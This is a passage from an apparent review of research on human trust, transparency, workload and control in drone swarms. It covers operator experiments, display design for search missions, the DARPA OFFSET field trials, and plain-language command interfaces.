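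The model's measure of performance has another problem in search missions. It compares the swarm's recent rate of finding survivors with half its average rate since the start. Suppose a swarm finds 24 of 30 survivors in the first ten minutes and one more in the next two. Its recent rate is 0.5 a minute, and half its average rate is just over 1, so the model counts its performance as poor, even though the swarm has slowed down mainly because few survivors are left to find. An operator who made the same comparison would lose trust in a swarm that had nearly finished the search.

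### From volunteers to military operators

Most of these participants had little in common with military operators. Hamdan and colleagues recruited theirs through Craigslist and word of mouth, and Nam and colleagues recruited people from two universities who had never controlled a swarm. Participants risked at most a small bonus. They saw all the robots from above on a screen, whereas an operator in the field may receive late reports from only some of the drones.

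Mator and Piper designed an experiment with fighter pilots that came closer to military conditions, and Dolan (2024) reports the results in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen experienced pilots each flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator, accompanied by four uncrewed aircraft. In four of the missions, one of these aircraft lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one of the four aircraft to attack a ground target. The pilots found the faulty aircraft more mentally demanding to deal with, but its error did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three.

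This result supports component-specific trust, and the pilots' experience may have helped them judge each aircraft separately. But thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the error was mild. The pilots also watched only four aircraft and could choose the one they trusted. Nobody can keep a separate opinion of each of 256 identical robots, and an operator who gives a swarm one order has to rely on the group. The study may therefore be a better guide to small teams of drones than to swarms. Lyons, who led the study, told Dolan that other researchers needed to repeat it with different people and tasks.

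Trained operators would probably react less to a few failures, because they would have seen damaged swarms finish their missions, so the effects in these experiments are unlikely to be the same size for them. They may still judge a swarm by its appearance, since this tendency seems to come from the difficulty of seeing how well a search is going, and even trained operators can't see which targets a swarm has missed. Capiola and colleagues recommend that displays show both the swarm's performance and the condition of its robots, which would give operators better evidence to judge by. Other experiments compare such evidence of reliability with explanations of the swarm's decisions as a basis for trust.

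In war, the cause of a failure matters as much as the number of drones lost. Hamdan and colleagues told participants only that the swarm might meet "unexpected countermeasures". They suggest future experiments compare a swarm damaged by terrain with one whose algorithms an enemy has corrupted. An operator may be right to let the rest of a swarm continue after a fifth of its drones have hit trees. But if an enemy has taken over a fifth of the drones through software they all share, the operator should distrust the whole swarm, including the drones that still seem to be working.

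## Experiments on seeing and explaining a swarm's decisions

An operator who loses part of a swarm needs to know why, and the positions of the surviving drones do not show it. Transparency is the extent to which an operator can see a swarm's state, the reasons for its behaviour and what it will do next. In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues treat transparency as the general concept that covers interpretability, explainability and predictability, and they say that researchers often use the term without defining it well.

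### Three kinds of opacity

A swarm can be opaque because it has too many drones to follow. An operator may have the positions of all 200 drones on the screen and still not know whether the group is spreading out or gathering. The screen already shows all the data the operator needs, so a good summary would solve the problem.

A decision can also be spread across messages that no single drone holds all of. Suppose twelve drones must choose between two roads. Seven first prefer the north road and five the south. Each drone then adopts the majority view among the neighbours it can hear, and after a few rounds all twelve favour the north. A summary of the drones' final states would show a unanimous choice. To recover the original split, software would have to collect every drone's first vote, which takes bandwidth that the swarm may not have.

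Finally, learned software can be hard to explain, even in a single drone. A drone's image software may have learned from thousands of photographs to mark certain shapes as vehicles, and its designers may be unable to say which features it responds to. A complete log of the swarm's messages would include drone 3's report of a vehicle, but not the reason its software classified the shape as one. The operator can still check the photograph or a record of how often the software has been wrong in similar light.

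These problems can occur together. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, write that a swarm's behaviour is hard to explain because its members communicate with each other and because they contain learned models. A map that colours the searched ground would help an operator keep track of many drones, but it would not explain a vote or a mistaken sighting.

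### Reliable swarms and transparent swarms

Opacity might make people trust a swarm less, or make their trust less accurate. The second would be more dangerous, because an operator could trust an opaque swarm completely and not notice when it was wrong.

Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) varied how reliable and how transparent a swarm was while 32 people performed tasks with it. People who trusted the swarm relied on it more and responded faster, whether their trust came from its reliability or its transparency. *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023) cites the experiment as evidence that reliability and transparency affect trust in different ways.

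Trust based on reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections (refusals of a wrong recommendation), and trust based on transparency with more. This suggests that people who had seen the swarm succeed tended to accept its recommendations, while people who could see how it worked were better at catching its mistakes. The results are correlations from a small group, so they do not prove that either kind of trust caused the difference. They do suggest that opacity need not lower trust at all, since people can trust a reliable swarm without seeing the reasons for its decisions.

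However, accepting every recommendation is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a swarm recommends 100 sites for a rescue team to visit, and 95 of the recommendations are right. An operator who accepts them all makes five mistakes. An operator who judges each site from a blurred picture and is right 90 per cent of the time makes ten. With clear evidence and 98 per cent accuracy, the operator makes only two. Checking a reliable swarm helps only if the operator has good evidence, so experimenters should count both the good and the bad recommendations that people reject.

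### Showing each drone or showing the group

Roundtree and colleagues compared a display that showed every drone with an abstract display that represented each group as a whole. One operator supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones over about two square kilometres of a city. Each group had to find the best site within 500 metres of its base, move there, and choose again from the new position. Drones returned to base to report the sites they found, and a group was ready to decide when 30 per cent of its drones supported a site. The operator could influence the choice and had to stop two groups from moving to the same place.

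The operators and their swarms performed better with the abstract display. It also reduced the differences between operators of different abilities, which matters to an organisation that cannot staff every mission with its most able operators. The display suited the task because an operator helping a group choose a site mainly needs to know how much support each site has, which 200 moving dots do not show.

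Roundtree and colleagues conclude that the abstract display was more transparent, but their definition of transparency includes how well the operator and the swarm perform. A display could therefore count as more transparent simply because it made the right button easier to find. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues acknowledge in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) that the first study needed further measures of what operators understood.

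The second study combined both displays with different decision procedures, and no single combination was the most transparent. A designer therefore can't pick the best display from one experiment and the best algorithm from another and assume they will work well together. The algorithm can also greatly affect the quality of the swarm's decisions, which a clearer display alone would not improve. Roundtree and colleagues report earlier work on a procedure that corrected for biases in the environment, such as an advantage for sites close to the base. Without an operator, it was slower than a procedure that considered only each site's value, but its accuracy on hard decisions was 57 per cent higher.

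In other experiments, too, the best display depended on the task. Roundtree and colleagues describe one in which people best predicted a swarm's future state when they saw either every member or just the swarm's centre and an ellipse around it. They preferred the ellipse when bandwidth was low. But people steering a swarm to a goal and around hazards did worse with abstract displays than with ones that showed individual members. In earlier work, Abioye and colleagues found that people preferred heat maps for large swarms, urgent tasks and tracking progress, but preferred to see individual drones when looking for faults.

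An operator on a real mission does all these things, sometimes within a minute. The best display is probably a summary that lets the operator inspect individual drones when something looks wrong. For this to work, the summary must preserve signs of trouble. An ellipse drawn around the swarm, for example, may look normal even when one drone's value has frozen and the others are drifting towards it.

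### Better pictures over a limited link

A swarm with a weak radio link may have to send low-quality pictures or make the operator wait for better ones. Abioye and colleagues tested this trade-off online with 120 people, only seven of whom had operated drones. Participants assigned simulated drones to search areas and decided whether the drones' pictures showed a human casualty. The researchers chose pictures in which people could easily confuse a casualty with an animal or a tree. Each person completed two eight-minute missions.

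One group had only low-resolution pictures. The other could request a better one, but an available drone then had to fly to the place, take the picture and return to base before the person could see it.

| | Low-resolution pictures only | Better pictures on request |
|---|---|---|
| Targets classified | 720 | 656 |
| Correct classifications | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
| Real casualties dismissed | 83 | 49 |
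| Average trust rating | 2.18 | 2.53 |
| Average workload rating | 4.14 | 4.84 |

People with access to better pictures trusted the swarm more, although it searched the same way. They were also more accurate, so their higher trust may have been justified. But the study did not measure whether they would have noticed a mistake by the swarm, because the participants made the final classifications.

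Abioye and colleagues conclude that the two groups performed about equally well, and warn that extra features can slow operators down. The finding of similar performance depends on their scoring, which gives speed twice the weight of accuracy. With more weight on accuracy, the group with better pictures would have scored higher. A rescue service might well prefer to give accuracy more weight, since a casualty whom an operator dismisses could die.

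In the published counts, people who could request a better picture did so for 311 of their 656 classifications and were right in 88 per cent of those cases. In the other cases they were right 86 per cent of the time, far more often than the group that had no choice. They probably asked mainly when the first picture was unclear. Operators may therefore need detailed evidence for only some decisions, which would help swarms with little bandwidth.

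People made 37 mistakes after requesting a better picture, and in 31 of them they dismissed a real casualty. These may have been the hardest cases, but a sharper picture in which nobody is visible can also make an operator too sure that nobody is there. A display could reduce this risk by marking where trees or rubble hide the ground.

### Two operators sharing the same robots

When several people command one swarm, each also needs to know what the others are doing. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, put 18 students into pairs and gave each pair nine laboratory robots. Each pair had eight minutes to move six objects into a goal area, using tablets that overlaid information on a live view of the room. If both people commanded the same robot, it followed the later order, so one person could cancel the other's plan without any robot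 malfunctioning.

Every pair tried four displays. One gave no information about the robots' tasks. Another attached labels and arrows to the robots, which a person could see only by pointing the tablet at the robots. A third used panels at the edge of the screen, with icons for all the robots and objects, a red warning for faults and a list of the other person's last three actions. The last combined the labels and the panels.

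People said they understood the robots best with the labels, but they trusted the system most with the panels. The labels alone ranked no higher for overall trust than the display with no information. People may have trusted the system more with the panels because these showed faults in robots outside the camera's view, so people did not have to wonder about the robots they could not see. The combined display was best for understanding what the other person was doing and why, and most people preferred it, although they found the situation more complex than with the labels or panels alone.

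The number of objects moved did not differ reliably between the displays, but there were only nine pairs, and their improvement with practice may have hidden a difference. The choice of display changed people's trust without measurably changing the results. A service that chose its displays by asking operators how much they trusted the system could select one that reassured them without improving the mission.

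The same could happen with larger swarms, since Nam and colleagues found that people tend to judge them by appearance. A better display would show progress towards the result the operator wants, such as how much of the forest the drones have searched well enough to find a person.

### What experts and drone operators want to know

Naiseh and colleagues asked 26 swarm experts to imagine a swarm searching for survivors after a hurricane. In one case the swarm suddenly stopped on its way to the search area. In another it failed to find all the casualties. The experts suggested explanations for each problem and listed the questions they would ask to investigate it.

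| Subject | Explanations suggested | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the drones | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 |
| Division of tasks | 14 | 8 |
| Design of the swarm | 5 | 6 |

The experts most often asked about agreement among the drones, such as how many had detected a casualty, which features they agreed on, and whether a dominant view was forming. Answering these questions may require information that no single drone has. Some experts also asked why a task went to one group of drones rather than another, or what would happen if the two groups exchanged tasks.

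The experts often blamed communication and hardware for a failure but seldom asked about them. The two subjects account for 35 of the 100 explanations but only 11 of the 57 questions. A display based only on the questions people ask might therefore leave out the condition of the radio links and the limits of the sensors. The difference between the explanations and the questions matters more than the exact counts, because the survey is small and most of the experts were researchers rather than operators.

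An operator could not tell from a map why the swarm had stopped, but the right response depends on the reason. The experts thought the drones might be charging as planned, avoiding an obstacle or waiting for slower members. In all three cases, the operator should leave the swarm alone. But if the drones had stopped because they could not agree on a route, waiting might achieve nothing.

Parnell, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, interviewed six drone operators who had logged between 6 and 400 hours of flying. None had operated a swarm, so their answers about swarms were guesses based on flying single drones. Their trust depended heavily on personal experience and on knowing the drone's current condition. One said he stopped trusting a drone entirely once it had flown out of sight after a fault, because he had no other way to check it.

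When they imagined swarms, the operators worried more about faults than about normal operation. "I don't care if it's doing what it's supposed to do," one said; he wanted to know what had failed and what the other drones would do about it. Another imagined half the drones landing without warning. They might be following a sensible rule to land when an aircraft approaches, with the other half too far away to need to, but an operator who did not know the rule would be alarmed. A third wondered how he would deal with one straying drone while managing the other nine.

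These answers seem to favour a quiet display that reports only faults. That would suit mechanical failures, but in many cases a swarm departs from its controller's intent without any fault. If an auction reassigns the only drone watching a damaged crossing, for example, every drone is still working normally and no fault alarm sounds. A swarm therefore also needs to report when it leaves part of an order undone, even if it has followed its rules.

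### A report on one decision

Designers have little guidance on how to turn these findings into a display. *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a systematic review of 55 papers, found very little advice on design. Roundtree and colleagues describe a three-level framework that is a common starting point in robotics. It covers what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. For a swarm, the expert survey suggests adding how much the drones agree. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of using drone swarms in disasters, recommends that displays also show conflicting data and the limits of the system's confidence.

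Together these give a swarm six things to report: its state, its reason, its confidence, any disagreement among the drones, its next action, and any limits it has reached. The search for the minibus in the flooded valley could illustrate these. Suppose the planners give a sawmill a 10 per cent chance of being the right place, or odds of 1 to 9. The image software reports a vehicle in 80 per cent of pictures that contain one and 20 per cent of pictures that do not. Each report of a vehicle therefore multiplies the odds by 4, and each picture without a report divides them by 4.

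Drones 1, 2 and 3 report a vehicle at the sawmill and drone 4 does not. The odds rise to 64 to 9 and then fall to 16 to 9, which is a probability of 64 per cent. In this version of the search play, the programmers have told all the searching drones to gather at any site that passes 60 per cent. The operator could then receive this report:

| Part of the report | What the operator reads | What the operator could do |
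|---|---|---|
| State | Drones 1 to 4 are flying to the sawmill. The upper valley is unsearched. Drone 5 is at the crossing. | Compare this with what the commander wants |
| Reason | The sawmill passed the 60 per cent threshold for gathering. | Raise the threshold |
| Confidence | 64 per cent, from four separate pictures. | Ask for a closer picture |
| Disagreement | Drone 4 photographed the same yard and found no vehicle. | Compare its picture with the others |
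| Next action | All four drones will arrive in 90 seconds and circle for five minutes. | Send one drone and keep three searching |
| Limits reached | Trees hide part of the yard. Drone 2's last report is 40 seconds old. | Wait for new information before deciding |

Confidence and disagreement need separate entries because very different evidence can produce the same probability. Two drones that both reported a vehicle would also have produced odds of 16 to 9 and a probability of 64 per cent, but drone 4's dissent gives the operator something to investigate. If drone 4 had the only clear view of the yard, the other three may have mistaken the same stack of timber for a minibus.

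The entry for limits prevents missing information from looking like a negative result. Longo cites tests in which drones estimated heart rates with an error of 14.3 beats per minute and failed to get a reading in a third of recordings. Movement, dirt, blood and skin tone affected the results. If a display leaves out a failed reading, a casualty the drone could not measure may seem less urgent than one it could, so the report should say that the measurement failed.

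The swarm can only report limits that its software can detect, such as hidden ground and late messages. It cannot warn that the planners forgot about a second road. The reason it gives may also be incomplete. "The sawmill passed 60 per cent" correctly states the rule that moved the drones, but it doesn't explain why the image software identified a vehicle. For learned software, it is more honest to show the photograph and the software's past error rate than to invent a reason.

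Even an accurate report can soon go out of date. One expert told Naiseh and colleagues that it might be better not to display an explanation that no longer matches the swarm's state. But an operator who sees nothing may assume that the last report still holds. It seems safer to keep the report on screen, show its age, and clearly mark it as outdated once the drones have changed course.

### When information becomes a burden

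An operator may not have time to read all these reports. If a swarm made ten decisions a minute and each report took 20 seconds to read, every minute of flight would produce 200 seconds of reading. The experts in the survey raised the same problem, and one warned that an explanation during an emergency could distract the operator and delay a response. In the picture experiment, people who could request better pictures also rated their workload higher.

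Summaries can reduce this burden. Naiseh and colleagues describe an experiment by Mualla and colleagues that compared no explanations, detailed explanations from every member of a swarm, and a filtered selection. Participants preferred the filtered selection, and it led to more trust and better understanding. The result supports shorter explanations, but the participants' preference does not show that the filter kept the right information.

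A filter can easily remove the information that matters most. Software that summarised the majority view would drop drone 4's report, and the operator would read that the swarm had found a vehicle at the sawmill. Longo warns against smoothing doubtful areas into a single score or colour for this reason. A good filter would always keep any dissenting report that could change the decision and any part of the order that the swarm had stopped carrying out. It could safely drop routine course changes.

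In the valley, the first line on the screen might read: "Four drones going to the sawmill; upper valley unsearched; drone 4 disagrees." The operator could open the rest. The picture experiment gives this arrangement some support, because people requested extra detail for about half their decisions and seem to have chosen the doubtful ones. But they could see when a picture was unclear. An operator will not ask for details about a decision that looks certain, so the first line has to show any doubt.

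The commander can reduce the number of reports further by saying before the flight which decisions matter. These depend on the mission, so no fixed filter would suit every flight. A swarm searching an empty forest could divide the ground without reporting it, and report only when it planned to leave an area unsearched. The same swarm near a helicopter's landing site would need to report every change of altitude.

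### Explanations that nobody can act on

Even a short and accurate explanation may give the operator no control. Longo, borrowing an earlier term, calls it a "transparency fallacy" when a system offers an explanation but nobody can review or correct the decision. For example, a screen might show that a swarm chose a casualty because of an 85 per cent thermal match and unusual movement. This could satisfy a formal rule requiring an explanation, even if the operator could not check the match or change the choice.

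The sawmill report could have this problem. Suppose the operator needs 10 seconds to read the summary, 30 to compare two pictures, 15 to decide and 5 to send an order. That adds up to a minute, leaving 30 seconds before the drones arrive. If the sawmill were only 40 seconds away, the drones would arrive before the order was sent. The operator could still send them back, but would lose some search time. But if the swarm were about to drop its only medical kit, an explanation that took a minute to use would come too late to stop it.

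The available commands matter as much as the time. If the screen offers only "continue" and "abort mission", an operator who doubts the sighting has to accept the whole plan or end the search, although the sensible response would be to send one drone to the sawmill and leave three in the valley. Designers should therefore plan the possible corrections together with the explanation, and test whether operators can make them in time.

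Longo also argues that human oversight is effective only if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. Without these, the operator may take the blame for failures that designers and managers caused. A detailed explanation can make this worse, because an investigator can point out that the warning was on the screen. A fair investigator would also ask how long it was there and what the operator could have done about it.

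Despite this objection, explanations can still be useful when there is no time to respond. If a log shows that the swarm gathered at the sawmill on weak evidence, the team can raise the threshold before the next flight, and the operator can learn when to expect the mistake. Longo himself recommends short reasons during a mission and fuller ones afterwards, with different detail for people in different roles. But a record that helps with the next mission does not give the operator control over the current one.

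Longo's argument comes from a review of other people's work, so it does not show how strongly an explanation without a remedy would affect trust. An experiment could measure this by giving two groups the same explanations of a swarm's choices and letting only one group correct the choices. If both groups trusted the swarm equally, people would be taking comfort from explanations that gave them no control. When decisions are too fast to correct, the commander's wishes have to be in the rules before take-off. For example, a rule could forbid the swarm from dropping its only medical kit without a person's approval.

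## The DARPA OFFSET trials and orders in plain language

An operator needs spare attention to correct a swarm, and a hundred vehicles might take up all of it. DARPA's OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested this between 2017 and 2021. It aimed to let one person send up to 250 air and ground robots into a city, using a library of group tactics much larger than Perdix's set of plays.

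### Two swarms in a mock town

DARPA planned six field exercises at military training sites built to resemble towns, though the fifth did not take place. Raytheon BBN led the team that built one complete system, CCAST, and Northrop Grumman led the team that built another, RISE. Both teams took part in the final exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an American army base. On the last day of joint trials, Raytheon BBN's team placed 140 real vehicles in its launch area and Northrop Grumman's team had 181, for a total of 321. Each team kept to its own half of the town.

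The task was to find a mock target and secure it. DARPA put printed codes on walls, roofs and boxes to represent clues, civilians, bombs and enemies. Some codes had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to stop its task until a mock medic revived it.

CCAST's tactics included following, flocking, surrounding an area and exploring the inside of a building. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes the tactic the team used most to gather information. Four drones with forward-facing cameras inspect the sides of a building, and a fifth with a downward-facing camera inspects the roof. The operator only has to choose the building. A central program called the dispatcher then picks the nearest free drones with the right cameras, and each drone plans its own route. The team also combined tactics into mission plans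 before a flight, and the operator started each phase with a signal.

Many roboticists would not call either system a swarm. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) says RISE is more accurately described as a multi-robot system, and CCAST's dispatcher assigned tasks centrally. OFFSET is therefore better evidence about commanding a large, mixed group than about trusting a leaderless one.

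### How hard the commander worked

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the two people who commanded the CCAST swarm at Fort Campbell, usually taking turns. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town, and could not see the real vehicles.

A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone recorded speech and a meter measured noise. Every five seconds, software converted these readings into an overall workload score. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate their workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

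Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 showed overload, which is about 3 per cent, or 31 minutes in 17 hours. The longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, and no score showed underload. Rain forced the team to hold four of the twelve measured shifts in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles, but leaving out those shifts hardly changes the percentage.

Some periods were much harder than the average. On 16 November, 16 per cent of the scores showed overload during the first 35 minutes of a shift, while DARPA's guests were watching. After they left, the figure fell below 5 per cent. The longest spell of overload came the next day, when the team was struggling with a failing network and had switched to 30 simulated vehicles. The number of vehicles alone therefore does not explain when the commander was overloaded.

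The 3 per cent figure is also less exact than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload, which they expected to be a major part of the job. Instead they used an average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter failed repeatedly, and stress seems to have made the commanders' physical workload look higher than it was.

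The commanders' accounts did not match the scores. One commander produced 263 of the 377 overload scores but did not recall being too overloaded to perform well. The other produced 114 but described feeling "red lined" when forced to keep selecting vehicles by hand. The scores do not measure how often overload caused either commander to make a mistake. Both had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier would probably find the work harder.

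### Vehicles that never left the launch area

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with a plain yes, but their count of 100 includes simulated vehicles. On 16 November, the team meant to launch all 91 of its real vehicles at once, and the commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team later added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, at least 12 of which must have been simulated. On 18 November, the team had 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, and two commanders working together deployed 110 of the 190.

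The commander gave orders to real and simulated vehicles in the same way, but the simulated ones were easier to command because they could not block one another and carried out their tactics automatically. Taranta and colleagues report a larger demonstration in which one person controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The workload measurements cover only CCAST's commanders, so they do not show how hard that person had to work.

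Crowding kept some vehicles from setting off. Satellite positioning could be off by up to 5 metres, so the team tried to keep vehicles 5 metres apart, but DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small. A drone that could not find a clear route had to hover, draining a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Many vehicles that did set off soon met a mock enemy and were out of action.

The network caused longer delays. CCAST's vehicles needed a clear line of sight to a base station, through which they communicated using LTE, a mobile-phone technology. On 17 November, the network kept failing for the first hour and a half of the shift. After each network restart, the team also had to restart every vehicle and the dispatcher. When the real drones launched, in winds gusting to 28 miles (45 kilometres) an hour, an older model began falling out of the sky.

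One person commanded the swarm, but many others kept it running. They changed batteries, watched for danger, ran the dispatcher and walked among the landed drones with the device that reactivated them. A military service that counted only the commander would badly underestimate the staff it needed.

### What the commander did when things went wrong

A blocked vehicle first looked for another route by itself, and the commander normally waited while it did. If it stayed stuck, the commander could "nudge" it, which made a drone climb a set distance and plan again. The commander could also stop it and give it a new task, or call it back.

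On the day of the visit, the commander began intervening sooner, to get the swarm over the town while the guests were watching. Writing these extra orders contributed to overload in the first five minutes. Later orders to large groups caused more blockages. Earlier experiments found that a swarm can do better when its operator waits, but the commander hurried for a reason unrelated to the swarm's condition.

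The exercise's highest workload score came when the commander was trying to work out which drones were still blocked, and whether those flying home had finished their tasks or been neutralised. On 17 November, the display had already stopped updating when the drones began to fall. Colleagues were asking for an immediate recall, but the commander had to repair the connection first and began sending the recall about six minutes after launch. On another occasion, the team kept giving orders even though the displayed positions were at least half a minute old.

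The dispatcher departed from the commander's intent even though no vehicle malfunctioned. During shifts that mixed real and simulated vehicles, it assigned both to new tasks. At one point, the commander had instructions to launch only simulated drones, because a real one taking off could endanger the safety crew. The dispatcher chose vehicles as designed but did not account for this limit, so the commander had to pick each vehicle by hand instead of using automatic selection.

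The commander was right to trust the dispatcher less, but picking individual vehicles took attention away from the rest of the mission. Both commanders said this added to their workload, and one called it tedious and prone to error. A setting that excluded real vehicles would have let the commander delegate the choice safely. Unjustified distrust would have created the same extra work, so both the operator's trust and the available controls affect how many vehicles one person can command.

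Adding a second commander did not clearly solve the problem. When the two divided the town on 18 November, one felt less busy because he trusted his partner to look after the other side. His partner felt busier, partly because it was hard to tell whose orders had caused what happened near the boundary.

### When the swarm grows or shrinks

The number of active vehicles at Fort Campbell kept changing as batteries ran low and mock enemies neutralised some of them. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) studied such changes in two online experiments with 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, the swarm had 4 to 20 drones and changed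 by two at a time or not at all. In the second, it had 8 to 24 and changed by as many as 16.

People tended to report the same or less workload after a small increase in the number of drones than when the number had not changed, and the same or more after a small decrease. Twelve drones would therefore tend to feel easier after ten than after fourteen. Hunt and colleagues suggest that gradual increases help people adjust, while some of the effort of watching a larger swarm persists after it shrinks. People may also have chosen a rating close to their previous one.

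When the number of drones changed by eight or more, these differences in workload faded, though people became less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues conclude that a large change shocks the operator into a mental reset. They had predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level, but they found the opposite. Some participants did describe large increases as stressful, but the evidence for a reset is weak, because the lack of a difference in workload does not show that one took place.

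The practical advice is to add drones gradually and, where possible, to remove enough at once to clear the lingering effort. Removing many at once could conflict with the mission, since it may leave ground unsearched. The advice also comes from a task that involved only watching. On 16 November, CCAST's commander was overloaded while the number of active vehicles was falling, because the commander was busy sending out more. For a working operator, having to replace lost drones may affect workload more than how many remain.

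### From menus to sentences

CCAST's commander gave orders by pointing at a building or vehicle in the virtual town and choosing a tactic from a menu. RISE used drawn gestures that worked on laptops, touchscreens and headsets. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes another method, which its developers tried at OFFSET's third field exercise. The user marks areas and their priorities on a tablet, and each drone keeps adjusting its movements to bring the swarm's share of time in each area closer to that area's share of the priority. If a farm has 60 per cent of the priority, the swarm should spend 60 per cent of its time there. The developers hoped this would free the user from constant supervision but had not yet tested its effect on workload.

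People were already using plain language at Fort Campbell. A team member would tell the commander to survey a particular building, and the commander would check the request and turn it into a tactic. Both commanders said these conversations added to their workload, especially when a colleague switched quickly between asking for information and asking for new tasks. Software that interpreted the requests could save time, but it would remove a person who might notice that a request was unclear.

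*Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026) proposes a way to turn short spoken or typed orders into tasks. To see how this might work in the flooded valley, suppose four drones are searching, drone 5 is watching the damaged crossing, and the operator says, "Send two drones to search the north bank, and keep clear of the helicopter."

| Step | Result | What could go wrong |
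|---|---|---|
| Software turns speech into text | The operator's sentence in writing | Wind turns "north bank" into "north bend" |
| It extracts the intent | Task: search. Number: two. Area: north bank. Limit: avoid the helicopter | The operator meant two more drones, besides one already there |
| It turns places into coordinates | A strip from the river to the road, and a circle of 300 metres around the helicopter | The helicopter is about to land somewhere else |
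| It divides the task | Drone 3 takes the western half and drone 5 the eastern half | Drone 5 leaves the crossing |
| It checks safety | The batteries are sufficient, the drones stay apart and no route enters forbidden airspace | The plan passes because it is safe to fly, even if it is not what the commander wanted |

De Cubber and Doroftei limit the danger by allowing only tasks that programmers have prepared in advance. They also want the software to avoid assumptions that the operator has not stated. This makes the software more predictable, but no software can avoid them all. The operator did not say exactly where the north bank ends or how far "clear of the helicopter" is, so the software has to assume both. It will also miss any limit that the operator leaves unstated, such as keeping a drone at the crossing.

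Verbruggen's objection to playbooks still applies if the set of tasks is fixed, however many ways the operator can phrase an order. A menu shows the operator what is available, whereas someone speaking freely may expect the software to interpret many more orders than it can. Allowing a wider range of orders would require more complex interpretation, and De Cubber and Doroftei acknowledge that this could make the system less predictable and increase the operator's workload.

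### Reading the order back

Their design summarises the planned actions before the drones carry them out. How many mistakes this catches depends on what the summary contains. Repeating the sentence would reveal that the software had misheard "north bank". Showing the search area and the circle on a map would reveal that it had used the helicopter's present position. To reveal the danger at the crossing, the software would have to compare the new plan with earlier orders and report what would stop. A useful summary might read:

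"Drone 3 will search the western half of the north bank and drone 5 the eastern half. Both will stay 300 metres from the helicopter's present position. No drone will watch the crossing."

The operator could then send drone 2 instead of drone 5 and move the circle to the landing site. If the summary were only "two drones will search the north bank", the operator would probably approve it, because it matches what they asked for.

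Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose several checks instead of one. One program turns an order such as "follow the red sedan" into commands, another finds the car in the drone's video, and a third gives each drone its own position. The operator can inspect each result before the drones act on it. If a drone is about to follow the wrong car, the operator can see whether the software misunderstood the order or picked out the wrong vehicle. The third program addresses a fault in the researchers' 2014 system. Drones sent to the same point would collide there, so Krishnan and Ting had added a small random distance to each destination.

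Separate checks take longer, and an error in one step can still carry over into the next. Krishnan and Ting also split the interpretation of orders between a small language model on the operator's phone and a larger one that needs an internet link. If jamming cut the link, an operator used to the larger model's interpretations could be left with a model that interpreted orders differently. The operator could still tap points on a map instead, as in the older system.

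Both papers propose designs without testing whether they help people catch more mistakes. An experiment could plant errors in the software's interpretations, some in the wording and some in the consequences, and count how many the operators notice before launch. It should run long enough to show whether people start approving summaries without reading them, which seems likely if the first fifty are correct. The commander should also see summaries of important orders, because an operator who has misunderstood the commander will approve a plan with the same misunderstanding.

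Plain language could have helped with some of OFFSET's problems. A commander can quickly say "Use only simulated drones," and the dispatcher could have carried out that order if programmers had given it a way to exclude real ones. But plain language would not have restored a failed network or shown the commander where the drones were.

### The case for central control

The software can summarize a plan before launch only if the plan already exists. In a swarm that allocates tasks by consensus, the drones divide the tasks only after they receive the order, so the summary cannot show that drone 5 will leave the crossing. De Cubber and Doroftei avoid this problem by using simple, explicit rules to divide the work.

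Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, make a broader case for central control in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*. They argue that in missions where failure could kill people or damage vital infrastructure, people must be able to understand what a swarm is doing and override it. A central planner has information from every vehicle, so its decisions can be explained in the context of the whole mission. Engineers can design it to make the same decision whenever it receives the same information, which helps them check it beforehand and investigate it afterwards. Central control also makes it clearer who is responsible, and the operator deals with one decision-maker instead of many.

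Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich distinguish a human in the loop, who takes part in the system's individual decisions, from a human on the loop, who only supervises the system but can change what it does. With a decentralised swarm, a person can still set limits before a mission or review decisions afterwards. But they think that people can hardly supervise such a swarm in real time, and that taking part in its individual decisions is virtually impossible. They rate the designs as follows.

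| | Central | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | High | Medium | High |
| Fault tolerance | Medium, with backups | High | High |
| Predictability | High | Low | Medium |
| Human involvement | High | Low | Low |
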